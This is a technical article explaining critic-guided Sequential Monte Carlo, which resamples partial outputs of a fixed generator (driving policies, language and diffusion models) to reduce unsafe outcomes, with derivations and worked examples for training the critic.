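# Sequential Monte Carlo guided by a learned critic: selecting particles to reduce unsafe generated outcomes

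## Generating with a population of particles

Sequential Monte Carlo guided by a learned critic draws safer outputs from a pretrained generative model, the generator, without changing it. The method suits generators that build their output step by step. It runs many unfinished outputs, called particles, side by side. A second model, the critic, is trained to score each particle by how likely it is to end safely. At intervals, the method drops the low-scoring particles and continues with extra copies of the high-scoring ones.

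In a driving simulator, for instance, the output is a few seconds of a car's motion, and the unsafe outcome is a collision. In a chatbot, it might be a toxic reply. The use of a population of particles comes from statistics and is more than thirty years old. The critic comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

### Generators that work in steps

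A driving policy is a model that takes in a traffic situation and returns a distribution over the car's next action. *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues, 2022) uses one that imitates human drivers. At each time step, the policy draws an action (an acceleration and a steering angle) for the current situation, and the simulator moves the car. A particle here is a partial trajectory, consisting of the actions so far and the traffic situation they led to.

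A language model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It draws each token from a distribution that depends on all the earlier tokens, so a particle is an unfinished text.

Diffusion models, which generate images among other things, are less obviously sequential. Training adds noise to real images until nothing of the picture remains, and teaches a network to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, drawing each slightly cleaner image at random given the noisier one. A particle is then a half-denoised image. This has a practical advantage over half a text, because the particle already covers the whole picture and the network can estimate from it what the finished image will look like. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion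 Models*, feed such estimates to existing scoring models.

### Redrawing whole outputs

The obvious way to get a safe output is rejection sampling, which generates a complete output, checks it, and starts again if it fails. The accepted outputs follow the generator's own distribution restricted to safe outcomes. Rejection sampling also needs few tries when unsafe outputs are rare. If a fraction $u$ of outputs is unsafe, it needs $1/(1-u)$ tries on average, which is about 1.02 when $u$ is 2%.

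An average unsafe rate doesn't show how failures cluster. Lioutas and colleagues built a toy environment in which an agent has to get past a barrier to a goal while others chase it. Their generator, a random walk towards the goal, failed in 84% of runs. Rejection sampling with up to a thousand tries still failed in 78% of cases, although that many tries would almost guarantee a safe run if every starting position carried the same 84% risk. Presumably most of the failures come from starting positions where the generator almost never succeeds, so redrawing whole runs from them helps very little.

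Best-of-N is the other simple baseline. It draws a fixed number $N$ of complete outputs, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The amount of computation is predictable, and the score can be graded instead of pass or fail. However, *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is used only after generation has finished, and that the procedure has no well-defined target distribution over outputs. As $N$ grows, the selected output moves closer to whatever the score rates most highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) lists "overoptimism" as the characteristic weakness of best-of-N for this kind of steering.

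Both baselines also use compute to finish outputs that went wrong early on. For example, they simulate a car to the end even after it has been speeding towards a wall for two seconds.

### Propose, weight, resample

Sequential Monte Carlo builds on importance sampling, a standard technique for studying one distribution through samples from another. We want samples from the target distribution, which here is the generator's distribution reweighted against unsafe outcomes, but we draw them from a different distribution, called the proposal. Each finished sample gets a weight equal to its unnormalised probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Picking one of the samples at random, in proportion to the weights, then gives an approximate draw from the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues,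 2024) describes this procedure for text.

In the simplest case, the proposal is the generator itself. Its probabilities then cancel from the ratio, leaving only the safety factor, for example 1 for a run without a collision and 0.01 for a run with one.

Importance sampling on whole outputs is as wasteful as best-of-N. The sequential version does the weighting along the way. At step $t$ every particle first draws its next piece $x_t$ from the proposal $q$. The sampler then multiplies the particle's weight by

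$$w_t = \frac{\gamma_t(x_{1:t})}{\gamma_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})\; q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is everything the particle contains up to step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is an intermediate target, an unnormalised distribution over outputs of length $t$. Finally the sampler may resample: it draws $N$ new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and sets all weights equal again. Heavy particles tend to come out with several copies, and light ones tend to disappear.

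The intermediate targets can be chosen freely, as long as the last target is the distribution one wants. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, stress that the intermediate targets are useful only insofar as they help to approximate the last one. Any reasonable choice leads to the same final distribution given enough particles, but the choice matters a great deal when there are only five or fifty.

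If the proposal is the generator and each intermediate target is the generator's probability times a running safety score $\phi_t$, the weight formula simplifies to $w_t = \phi_t/\phi_{t-1}$. The sampler then only needs to draw from the generator, not evaluate its probabilities. This is useful for driving policies, some of which can generate samples but can't compute their probabilities.

Suppose four simulated cars have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, scaled to sum to one. *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) describes a resampling method that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds where it falls among the running totals of the weights, here 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A draw of 0.35 selects the first car, and a draw of 0.84 selects the third. Over four draws, the first car gets 2.8 copies on average and each of the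 others gets 0.4. Each lower-weight car has about a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) of not being selected at all, and the first car has about a 24% chance ($0.7^4$) of taking all four places.

Resampling keeps the population at $N$. One could instead accept or reject each particle separately, with a probability that depends on its weight. Gordon and colleagues also discuss this alternative, but object that the number of survivors is then random and keeps shrinking.

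How often should the sampler do this? The usual guide is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar w_i^2}$$

with $\bar w_i$ the weights scaled to sum to one. For the four cars this is $1/(0.49+0.01+0.01+0.01)$, or about 1.9. Four equal weights would give 4, and a single car holding all the weight would give 1. So these four cars are worth roughly two. A common rule, which *ABC Samplers* (2018) gives, is to resample when the effective sample size falls below $N/2$. The four cars are just under that line.

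Waiting for a threshold makes sense because resampling can delete particles even when their weights are equal. With four equally weighted particles, one round deletes any given particle with probability $0.75^4$, about 32%. Never resampling is no better, because it wastes computation on particles with very little weight. If a particle loses a fifth of its weight relative to its neighbours at every step, it has about 1% of its original relative weight after twenty steps, but the sampler still uses as much computation on it as on any other particle.

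The effective sample size depends only on the weights, a limitation that matters for safety work. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) observe in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it returns to $N$ after every resampling step, even if all $N$ particles are now copies of one. They also show that the formula rests on a chain of rough approximations, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

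### Why the plain method brakes too late

The method described so far does not use a critic. The simplest running score records only what has already happened. It stays at 1 until the car hits something, then drops sharply. This works badly for accidents because the score doesn't change until the collision has happened.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary truck and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1.5 seconds before it would reach the truck. At ten steps per second, that is fifteen steps before any weight changes. Suppose the generator brakes in time in one run out of fifty. With five particles, the chance that none brakes in time is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. In that case, all five have equal weights until they crash. The crash multiplies every weight by the same penalty, so the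 weights are still equal after scaling and the effective sample size stays at 5 throughout.

In the failure Lioutas and colleagues describe, every particle is closing on the obstacle at speed, and the sampler's output makes the collision look inevitable only because no particle braked earlier. Even if one of the five cars did brake, a problem remains, because that car takes almost all the weight at impact and resampling fills the population with copies of its history.

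Adding particles reduces failures, but slowly. In the example, it takes about 150 particles to have a 95% chance that at least one brakes in time. Lioutas and colleagues ran plain sequential Monte Carlo from 500 random starting positions in the toy environment with the barrier. It failed in 77% of runs with one particle, 49% with five, and 18% with fifty.

This problem is mostly absent in tracking, for which statisticians first developed the method, because a new measurement arrives at every step and immediately changes the weights. An accident gives no measurement until it happens, so the sampler needs to use information about it earlier. Naesseth and colleagues compare two sequences of intermediate targets that end at the same final distribution, one using each piece of evidence as it arrives and the other using all of it at the last step. They note that using the evidence earlier will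 often give more accurate results.

A critic is a learned function that scores a partial sample by its expected future safety, ideally the average safety factor over all the ways the generator might continue from there. When the intermediate target includes this score, the particle in which the car brakes gets more weight than the others while their cars still have room to stop, so resampling copies it early enough to help. A later correction can divide the score out of the weight so that the final target does not depend on the critic. Using a critic can reduce diversity. If it strongly favours a few particles early on, their descendants fill the population, and the finished samples share most of their history, including the parts unrelated to safety. Lioutas and colleagues report that their driving trajectories stayed about as varied as the generator's own. That result may not carry over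 to other settings, and *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) adds a step after each resampling solely to move the duplicates apart.

### Where the method came from

Gordon and colleagues developed the bootstrap filter in 1993 to track a moving target from noisy readings of its direction. Methods of this kind became known as particle filters. According to Cappé, Godsill and Moulines, the field commonly regards the 1993 paper as the first instance of modern sequential Monte Carlo. However, Johansen (2023), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, points to a little-cited 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea.

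Sequential Monte Carlo can be extended from tracking to planning by treating a good future as if it were an observation and inferring which actions would explain it. In 2019, Piche, Thomas and colleagues built a planner this way in *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo methods*. They included a learned value function (the expected future reward from a given state) in the particle weights. Computing these weights requires the next state, so the simulator has to run for every particle before any are selected. CriticSMC, an algorithm by Lioutas and colleagues, scores the action instead of the next state, so it can score many possible actions for each particle and simulate only the selected ones.

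Zhao and colleagues introduced learned scores of this kind to language models in 2024, calling them twist functions. Terms vary across the literature, but the mathematics is more consistent. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, treats planning with sequential Monte Carlo as a special case of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Wu and colleagues were the first to study the approach for diffusion models, in 2023, and Singhal and colleagues later extended it to text diffusion and to scores without usable gradients.

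Some of the newest work uses no trained critic. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate how well a partial text will turn out by generating several continuations and scoring them, which avoids training but adds computation at every use. In *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference*, Garrett, Yan and Kingston (2026) run the propose, weight and resample loop on a real robot arm, with a programmed cost function instead of a learned one. They treat the resampling threshold as a setting to tune for each task.

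## Defining the unsafe outcome and what the critic must predict

Before training a critic, the user must decide which outcomes count as unsafe and how strongly to penalise them. In the toy environment, Lioutas and colleagues count an infraction if the agent hits another agent, hits a wall or leaves the area. In their driving tests, they count collisions. For text, the label usually comes from a classifier run on the finished reply, and a critic trained on such labels also learns the classifier's mistakes.

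### A penalty or a hard condition

The target distribution multiplies the generator's probability of each complete output by the exponential of a reward:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the generator's distribution, $r(x)$ is the total reward of output $x$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) motivates the exponential by attaching to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is that step's reward. Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives the formula above. This interpretation works as long as no reward is positive, which is true of penalties.

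Lioutas and colleagues give each step a reward of 0 if it satisfies the constraint and $-b$ if it doesn't. One infraction therefore multiplies a run's relative probability by $e^{-b}$, and two multiply it by $e^{-2b}$.

Suppose that at most one infraction can happen, and that it happens in a fraction $p$ of the generator's runs. The safe runs keep their total probability of $1-p$, while the unsafe runs shrink from $p$ to $p\,e^{-b}$. Dividing by the new total gives the unsafe rate under the target:

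$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-b}}$$

At a motorway-style merge in the driving data of Lioutas and colleagues, the generator collides in 2.52% of runs. The penalty $b$ divides the odds of an infraction by $e^b$, so the target's rate is about 0.94% with $b=1$ and about 0.017% with $b=5$. Reducing the rate from 2.52% to 1% takes a penalty of about 0.94, and reducing it from the toy environment's 84% to 1% takes about 6.25. *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) has a normaliser of the same form for the opposite case, where samples that land in a chosen half of the plane receive a bonus.

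Many papers divide the reward by a temperature $\alpha$ before exponentiating. Levine points out that this adds no generality, since one can fold the constant into the reward. However, a published penalty can't be interpreted without its temperature.

The hard condition is the limit of an infinite penalty. Unsafe runs then have probability zero, and the target is the distribution that rejection sampling draws from. A large finite penalty has nearly the same effect. Lioutas and colleagues set it to 10,000 in one small demonstration. A moderate finite penalty keeps the weights usable when every particle has crashed, whereas an infinite penalty would make them all zero, so they couldn't be scaled to sum to one.

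Either choice preserves the relative probabilities of safe runs. If left turns are twice as common as right turns in the generator's safe runs, they are also twice as common under the target. The car parks only about as often under the target as it does in those safe runs, whereas a method that only maximised the reward could avoid a collision penalty by parking the car.

### What the target costs in variety

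The usual measure of how far a distribution $q$ has moved from the generator is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The KL divergence from the generator to $q$ is the average, over samples from $q$, of the log of the ratio between a sample's probability under $q$ and its probability under the generator. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

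Conditioning on safety multiplies the probability of every safe run by $1/(1-p)$, so the divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$. For the merge, with $p = 0.0252$, this is 0.026 nats. For the toy environment, with $p = 0.84$, it is 1.83 nats, because each safe run becomes 6.25 times as likely.

No other way of producing only safe outputs stays closer to the generator by this measure. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove this while working on a different problem, how to build safety training data for reasoning models. For any distribution $q$ that contains only safe outputs,

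$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = -\ln(1-p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0^{\text{safe}})$$

where $p_0^{\text{safe}}$ is the generator conditioned on safety. The last term is the excess, and it vanishes only for exact conditioning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains the same decomposition, along with a counterpart for soft constraints: among all distributions that reach a given average score, exponential reweighting has the lowest divergence. At the merge, a penalty of 1 costs 0.0066 nats and a penalty of 5 costs 0.024.

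Lee and colleagues also give a bound in more familiar units than nats. For any property of the output scored between 0 and 1, conditioning on safety changes the average score by at most the unsafe rate $p$. Suppose 30% of the generator's runs at the merge include a lane change. With an unsafe rate of about 2.5%, the share under the target must lie between about 27.5% and 32.5%. With an unsafe rate of 84%, the bound allows almost anything.

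When accidents are rare, the target removes very little variety from the generated trajectories. If a sampler returns nearly identical trajectories at a place where the generator crashes in 2.5% of runs, the cause is almost certainly the sampler or the critic.

This argument requires the unsafe rate for each scene, not an average. Across the four locations in the driving data, the generator's collision rate ranges from 0.58% at two roundabouts to 2.52% at the merge, and it must also vary between scenes at the same location. If 3% of the scenes at the merge carried an 84% risk and the rest carried none, the average would still be 2.52%. Conditioning would then shift the generator's distribution by 1.83 nats in the dangerous scenes and leave it unchanged in the others. A penalty of 5 would leave a collision rate of 3.4% in the dangerous scenes, or 0.10% overall, which is about six times what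 the formula gives for the average rate.

The same applies to text, where each prompt has its own normalising constant, as Zhao and colleagues note. The formula should be applied to each scene or prompt separately, and the results then averaged.

### The ideal critic

The target is a distribution over complete outputs, but the sampler has to choose between incomplete ones. To find out how often a partial output $x_{1:t}$ should appear, add up the target's probabilities over all the ways of finishing it:

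$$\sigma(x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x_{1:t})\; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{r(x_{1:T})} \,\middle|\, x_{1:t}\right]$$

This is the generator's probability of the partial output times the average of $e^{r}$ over the generator's own continuations. The ideal critic is the log of that average:

$$V^*(x_{1:t}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{r(x_{1:T})} \,\middle|\, x_{1:t}\right]$$

The expectation is under the unchanged generator, so the critic only has to predict what this generator would do next, not what a safer policy would do.

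When only one infraction is possible, such as a crash, the critic only has to predict its probability. If the generator would go on to crash with probability $u$, then $V^* = \ln(1-u+u\,e^{-b})$. For example, suppose the car approaching a stationary truck has a 98% chance of crashing if it is still at full speed and a 2% chance if it has begun to brake. With $b=5$, the averages of $e^{r}$ are about 0.027 and 0.98, so the braking car gets 37 times the weight.

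Computing the average over all continuations at once is rarely feasible, but it breaks down into single steps. For a driving policy $\pi$ in a simulator without randomness, let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the ideal score of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, counting only penalties from that point on. Then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\!\left[e^{Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

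This is the soft Bellman recursion. Like the ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, it sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The ordinary equation summarises the values of the next actions by their mean or maximum, whereas the soft version uses log-mean-exp, which exponentiates the values, averages them and takes the log. At the last step $Q$ is the reward, and we can compute earlier values by working backwards from there.

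*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* proves that this critic minimizes the variance of a particle's weight, given the scores at the following step. That variance has two parts. One comes from the randomness of the next step and does not depend on the current critic. The other is zero exactly when the critic equals the log-expectation, up to a constant. This holds for any proposal. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) covers the case in which the ideal critic also shapes the proposal. Every weight after the first is then exactly 1, so the particles' relative weights stop changing and further resampling is unnecessary.

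The score matters only up to a constant because all particles in a population start from the same scene or prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the scene cancels when the weights are scaled. A critic that only detects dangerous junctions gives all five cars at such a junction the same low score, so it cannot favour any of them. To guide selection, it must predict how the danger differs among the five cars.

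*LatticeSMC* (2026) measured how much of the variation in the exponentiated reward could be predicted from partial outputs. For a reward based on beat alignment, the share was at most 14%, so even the ideal critic would be close to constant. For a reward based on repetition, the share was 90% when pooled across conditions, but far lower among particles generated under the same condition. Partial outputs would also predict little about an unsafe outcome that depends mainly on the last few steps. If a harmful prompt makes almost every reply unsafe, a critic could easily distinguish that prompt from others but be much worse at distinguishing between particles generated from it.

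### Log-mean-exp, mean and maximum

Suppose a state has two equally likely next actions, one with a score of 0 and the other −10. The log-mean-exp of the scores is $\ln(0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-10})$, or about −0.69, while the mean is −5 and the maximum is 0.

Exponentiating each score gives the factor that multiplies the particle's weight. A score of −0.69 halves the weight, which is correct because half of the particle's futures are safe. A score of −5 cuts the weight to 0.7% of its previous value, so resampling would almost certainly drop a particle that had an even chance of ending safely. A score of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, which would be correct only if the generator always picked the safe action.

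The maximum does worse as the safe action gets rarer. If only one of a hundred equally likely actions is safe, the log-mean-exp falls to about −4.6, but the maximum is still 0. The maximum would be appropriate for an agent that always takes the best action, but here the generator chooses the next actions, and it will probably choose a bad one.

Lioutas and colleagues trained two critics at the merge, one with the maximum and one with log-mean-exp. The generator alone had a collision rate of 2.52%, which fell to 1.91% with the maximum and 1.38% with log-mean-exp. The two critics differed more in realism. The average distance from the recorded human trajectory, taking the best of six samples, was 0.30 for the generator alone, 0.37 with log-mean-exp and 1.04 with the maximum. Their measure of diversity fell from 2.20 to 0.94 with the maximum and barely changed with log-mean-exp.

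They attribute this to risk-avoiding behaviour caused by the maximum. It isn't obvious why the maximum would have that effect, since in theory it makes a critic underestimate danger. The results favour log-mean-exp, but the explanation for them seems less certain.

### One function under several names

Papers give this function different names and sometimes different scales. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) calls it the optimal value function and multiplies the log by the temperature. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses "value" for the plain probability that a partial reply will end safely. This probability equals the average of $e^{r}$ under a hard condition, which sets $e^{r}$ to 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one.

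| Work | Name | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lioutas and colleagues | soft Q-function, heuristic factor | log |
| Levine | backward message | plain average of $e^{r}$; its log is the soft Q-function or soft value |
| Zhao and colleagues | optimal twist function | plain average |
| *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* | soft value function | log, times the temperature $\alpha$ |
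| *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* | optimal value function | log, times the temperature $\beta$ |
| *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* | Doob reward | log |
| Einbinder and colleagues | value function | probability of a safe ending |

A larger $\beta$ is stricter in the work of Lioutas and colleagues, where it denotes the penalty, but more lenient in the work on discrete diffusion, where it denotes the temperature.

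Methods that share a name can also have different targets. Einbinder and colleagues describe a common rule for steering text that multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the probability of a safe ending and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The rule averages over endings before exponentiating, whereas the ideal critic exponentiates first. If one token has $V=1$ and another has $V=0.5$, exact conditioning on safety halves the relative probability of the riskier token, while the exponential rule with $\lambda=5$ divides it by about 12. The rule correctly solves a different optimisation problem, so its output doesn't follow the generator's distribution conditioned on safety.

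Einbinder and colleagues prefer a threshold. They forbid any token whose $V$ is below some $c$ and leave the others in their original proportions, which changes fewer replies that would have been safe anyway. By their bound, a threshold of 0.1 interferes with at most 0.29% of the safe replies when the values are exact and 2.52% of the prompt's replies are unsafe. However, the critic then determines the target itself, so if the critic is wrong, a later correction has no separate target to restore.

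### When the world is random

So far all the randomness has come from the generator. On a real road, the outcome also depends on things the car's policy doesn't control, such as whether another driver gives way. Conditioning on a safe outcome then selects for luck as well as good decisions.

Suppose the generator picks a cautious or a risky action for a car with equal probability. The cautious action never leads to a crash, and the risky one does half the time. Half of all runs are then cautious and safe, a quarter are risky and safe, and a quarter are risky and end in a crash. Conditioning on no crash leaves the first two groups, so the risky action still appears in one run out of three. If the car chooses its actions with these probabilities on the road, it crashes in one run out of six, even though the plan contained no crashes. The generator's own crash rate is one in four.

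Levine traces this optimism to the recursion. With random dynamics, the log-mean-exp is taken over the possible next states as well as the next actions, so one good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones. The calculation in effect lets the agent influence random outcomes, with a penalty for doing so.

A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. In the example, even an infinite penalty leaves a one in three chance of choosing the risky action. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared the kinds of inference that earlier work had used for planning and found them adequate only where the dynamics have little randomness. In their formulation, scaling up the reward before exponentiating moves the planner from risk-neutral towards risk-seeking.

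More data doesn't solve this problem either. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A model that imitates only the runs that earned 1 still gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. The paper proves that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve an outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. It lists driving and conversation among the tasks where randomness is a concern.

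Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed, so the recursion takes an ordinary mean over the environment's random outcomes and keeps the log-mean-exp for the agent's own actions. In the example, the risky action then scores $-b/2$. With $b=5$ the agent chooses it 7.6% of the time and crashes in 3.8% of runs, compared with 16.7% under the optimistic recursion. With $b=10$ the crash rate falls to about 0.3%, so a larger penalty again reduces crashes. The penalty has to stay finite, because an infinite one gives a score of minus infinity to any action that could cause a crash, and on a real road that may be every action.

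The sampler can reintroduce the same bias if each particle gets its own random draw of the world, because resampling then favors particles with lucky draws. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) addresses this by making particles that take the same action in the same situation share the same outcome. In a test on a slippery grid where the start is next to a swamp, the agent mostly stepped away from the swamp first when outcomes were shared. When outcomes were independent, it often took the shortest path to the goal and risked slipping into the swamp.

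This bias doesn't affect a single generated image or text, because the sampler delivers the output it selected. It also doesn't affect the driving tests of Lioutas and colleagues, where the other cars replay recorded movements and the simulator is deterministic, so a plan that avoids a collision during planning also avoids it when carried out. They acknowledge that the bias would appear with random dynamics. A car would face such dynamics among drivers who react to it.

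## Training the critic

Evaluating the ideal critic exactly for every particle at every step takes far too much computation, so most methods train a neural network to approximate it. These methods differ mainly in whether the network learns from single steps, labelled finished outputs, or a comparison between two populations of partial outputs.

### Soft Q-learning

Lioutas and colleagues train their critic on single steps. Each training example consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The soft Bellman recursion gives the correct score for the action if the scores of the next actions are known. They aren't, so the method substitutes the critic's own current estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. The loss is

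$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2\Big],\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\,\ln\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{Q_{\bar\phi}(s_{t+1},\,a^{j}_{t+1})}$$

The method computes the target $y_t$ by drawing $K$ possible next actions from the generator, scoring each one, taking the log-mean-exp of the scores, multiplying it by a discount $\gamma$ and adding the reward. Training then moves the critic's score towards $y_t$. Over repeated updates, the last action before a crash gets a low score first, then the action before that, and so on.

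$K$ must be large enough for the samples to include rare safe actions. In the earlier example, where only one next action in a hundred is safe and the others score −10, the correct log-mean-exp is about −4.6. With $K=10$, about nine in ten sets of samples contain no safe action, and the average target is about −9.3. With $K=128$, it is about −5.9. A small $K$ thus makes the critic's scores too low in situations where few actions are safe. Drawing many actions adds little computation for a driving policy, because most of the computation is spent processing the scene, which is done only once per state.

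Lioutas and colleagues set the discount to 0.99, which makes training more stable but introduces an error in the other direction. With a penalty of 5, a crash that is certain to happen in fifteen steps scores about −4.3 instead of −5, so the particle keeps twice the weight it should.

Two other standard reinforcement learning techniques help stabilise training. The scores inside the target come from a slowly updated copy of the critic, the target network ($\bar\phi$ in the formula), so that the target doesn't shift abruptly each time the critic is updated. Prioritised replay stores past steps (1.5 million in the driving tests) and trains the critic more often on some of them, typically those where its error was largest.

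The training steps come from running CriticSMC with the current critic. This matters because selection moves particles into situations that the generator alone would rarely reach, and the critic needs to be accurate there too. The generator stays fixed, so the critic is trained without also training a policy. Even so, Lioutas and colleagues suggest regularisation as future work, to guard against critics that get worse late in training.

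### Why a maximum makes driving timid

Replacing the log-mean-exp with a maximum gives ordinary, or "hard", Q-learning. In the merge comparison, the hard critic did worse than the soft one on collisions, diversity and realism. The cars also made less progress, scoring 14.98 on the paper's measure, compared with 15.91 for the soft critic and 16.43 for the generator alone.

The maximum may explain the timid driving because it scores each step as if the safest possible driving will follow, although in theory it should make a critic too lenient. The reward contains only collision penalties, so the safest continuation is often to slow down and stay slow. The hard critic therefore scores braking as if the car will stay slow, whereas the soft critic's score accounts for the human-like generator's tendency to speed up again. Going slowly may keep a small advantage even though a faster car could also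 brake later, because the critic's input is only two recent images of the scene, which leave the other cars' next moves uncertain. If every scene has one such cautious continuation, the selected trajectories will also look alike.

Estimation errors probably contribute. If 128 next actions are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the maximum overshoots the true value by about 2.6, while the log-mean-exp overshoots it by only about 0.5. Bootstrapping repeats the overshoot at every step. The scores then partly reflect where the network is noisy, and the sampler keeps choosing actions whose scores are too high by chance.

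The ablation doesn't separate these two explanations. It also covers only one location. The soft critic's figures match those from the paper's online-control test, in which a single particle chooses among 128 candidate steps. With one particle, there is no population to reweight afterwards, so any error in the critic directly affects how the car drives.

### Learning from finished outputs

When complete runs are cheap, the critic can learn from how they ended, without bootstrapping. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced for text in 2021, treats this as a classification task. Let $y$ be 1 if the finished output is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let $\psi$ be the critic's predicted probability of a safe ending. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier:

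$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\ln\psi(x_{1:t})+(1-y)\ln\big(1-\psi(x_{1:t})\big)\big]$$

The best possible $\psi$ is the true probability that the generator will finish a partial output safely, which is the ideal critic for a hard condition. If the penalty is finite and there is at most one infraction, substituting $u=1-\psi$ into the earlier formula for $V^*$ gives the score.

The partial outputs can come from anywhere, as long as the generator produces the continuations. This is useful when accidents are rare. Ten thousand runs at the merge contain only about 250 collisions, but running the generator twenty times from a moment shortly before each one gives far more examples of the situations the critic has to distinguish.

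For graded rewards, the critic can instead learn to predict $e^{r}$ with a squared error loss. This loss has the correct optimum, but it barely penalizes large relative errors in small values. If the true average is 0.001 and the critic predicts 0.01, the squared error is less than 0.0001, but the particle gets ten times the weight it should.

Predicting $r$ avoids this problem but learns the mean reward instead of the log-mean-exp. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) accept this bias in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, where they train critics for language-model agents. The bias is small for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mean is 0.5 and the log-mean-exp is 0.62. If it is equally likely to be 0 or −10, the mean is −5 and the log-mean-exp is −0.69. Predicting $r$ is therefore much riskier for strong safety penalties than for the task scores in their tests.

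Strong penalties also weaken the available guarantees. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, study a sampler that steers each step by a learned critic $\hat v_t$ and never corrects for its errors. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, its output distribution $\hat p$ differs from the target $\sigma$ by at most

$$d_{TV}(\hat p,\sigma)\le\frac{e^{2B}}{2}\sqrt{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v_t-v_t)^2\big]}$$

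where $v_t$ is the ideal critic, the expectation is over the generator's own partial outputs, and $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Only the spread of the rewards matters, so a single penalty of 2 corresponds to $B=1$ and a penalty of 10 to $B=5$. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, the square root has to be below 0.027 in the first case and below 0.00001 in the second. No realistic critic is that accurate. The bound is a worst case, though, and actual errors may be much smaller.

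### Comparing two populations

Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, compares the partial outputs that the target would contain with those that the critic currently favours. The current critic $\psi_\theta$ defines an intermediate distribution $\pi_t^\theta$ proportional to $p_0(x_{1:t})\,\psi_\theta(x_{1:t})$. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences from the target $\sigma$ to this distribution, one for each length $t$. Training follows the negative gradient:

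$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\psi_\theta(x_{1:t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t^\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\psi_\theta(x_{1:t})\big]\Big)$$

The first expectation raises the critic's score on samples from the target, called positives. The second, which comes from differentiating the normalising constant of $\pi_t^\theta$, lowers the score on samples from the critic's own distribution, called negatives. When the two distributions match, the terms cancel and training stops.

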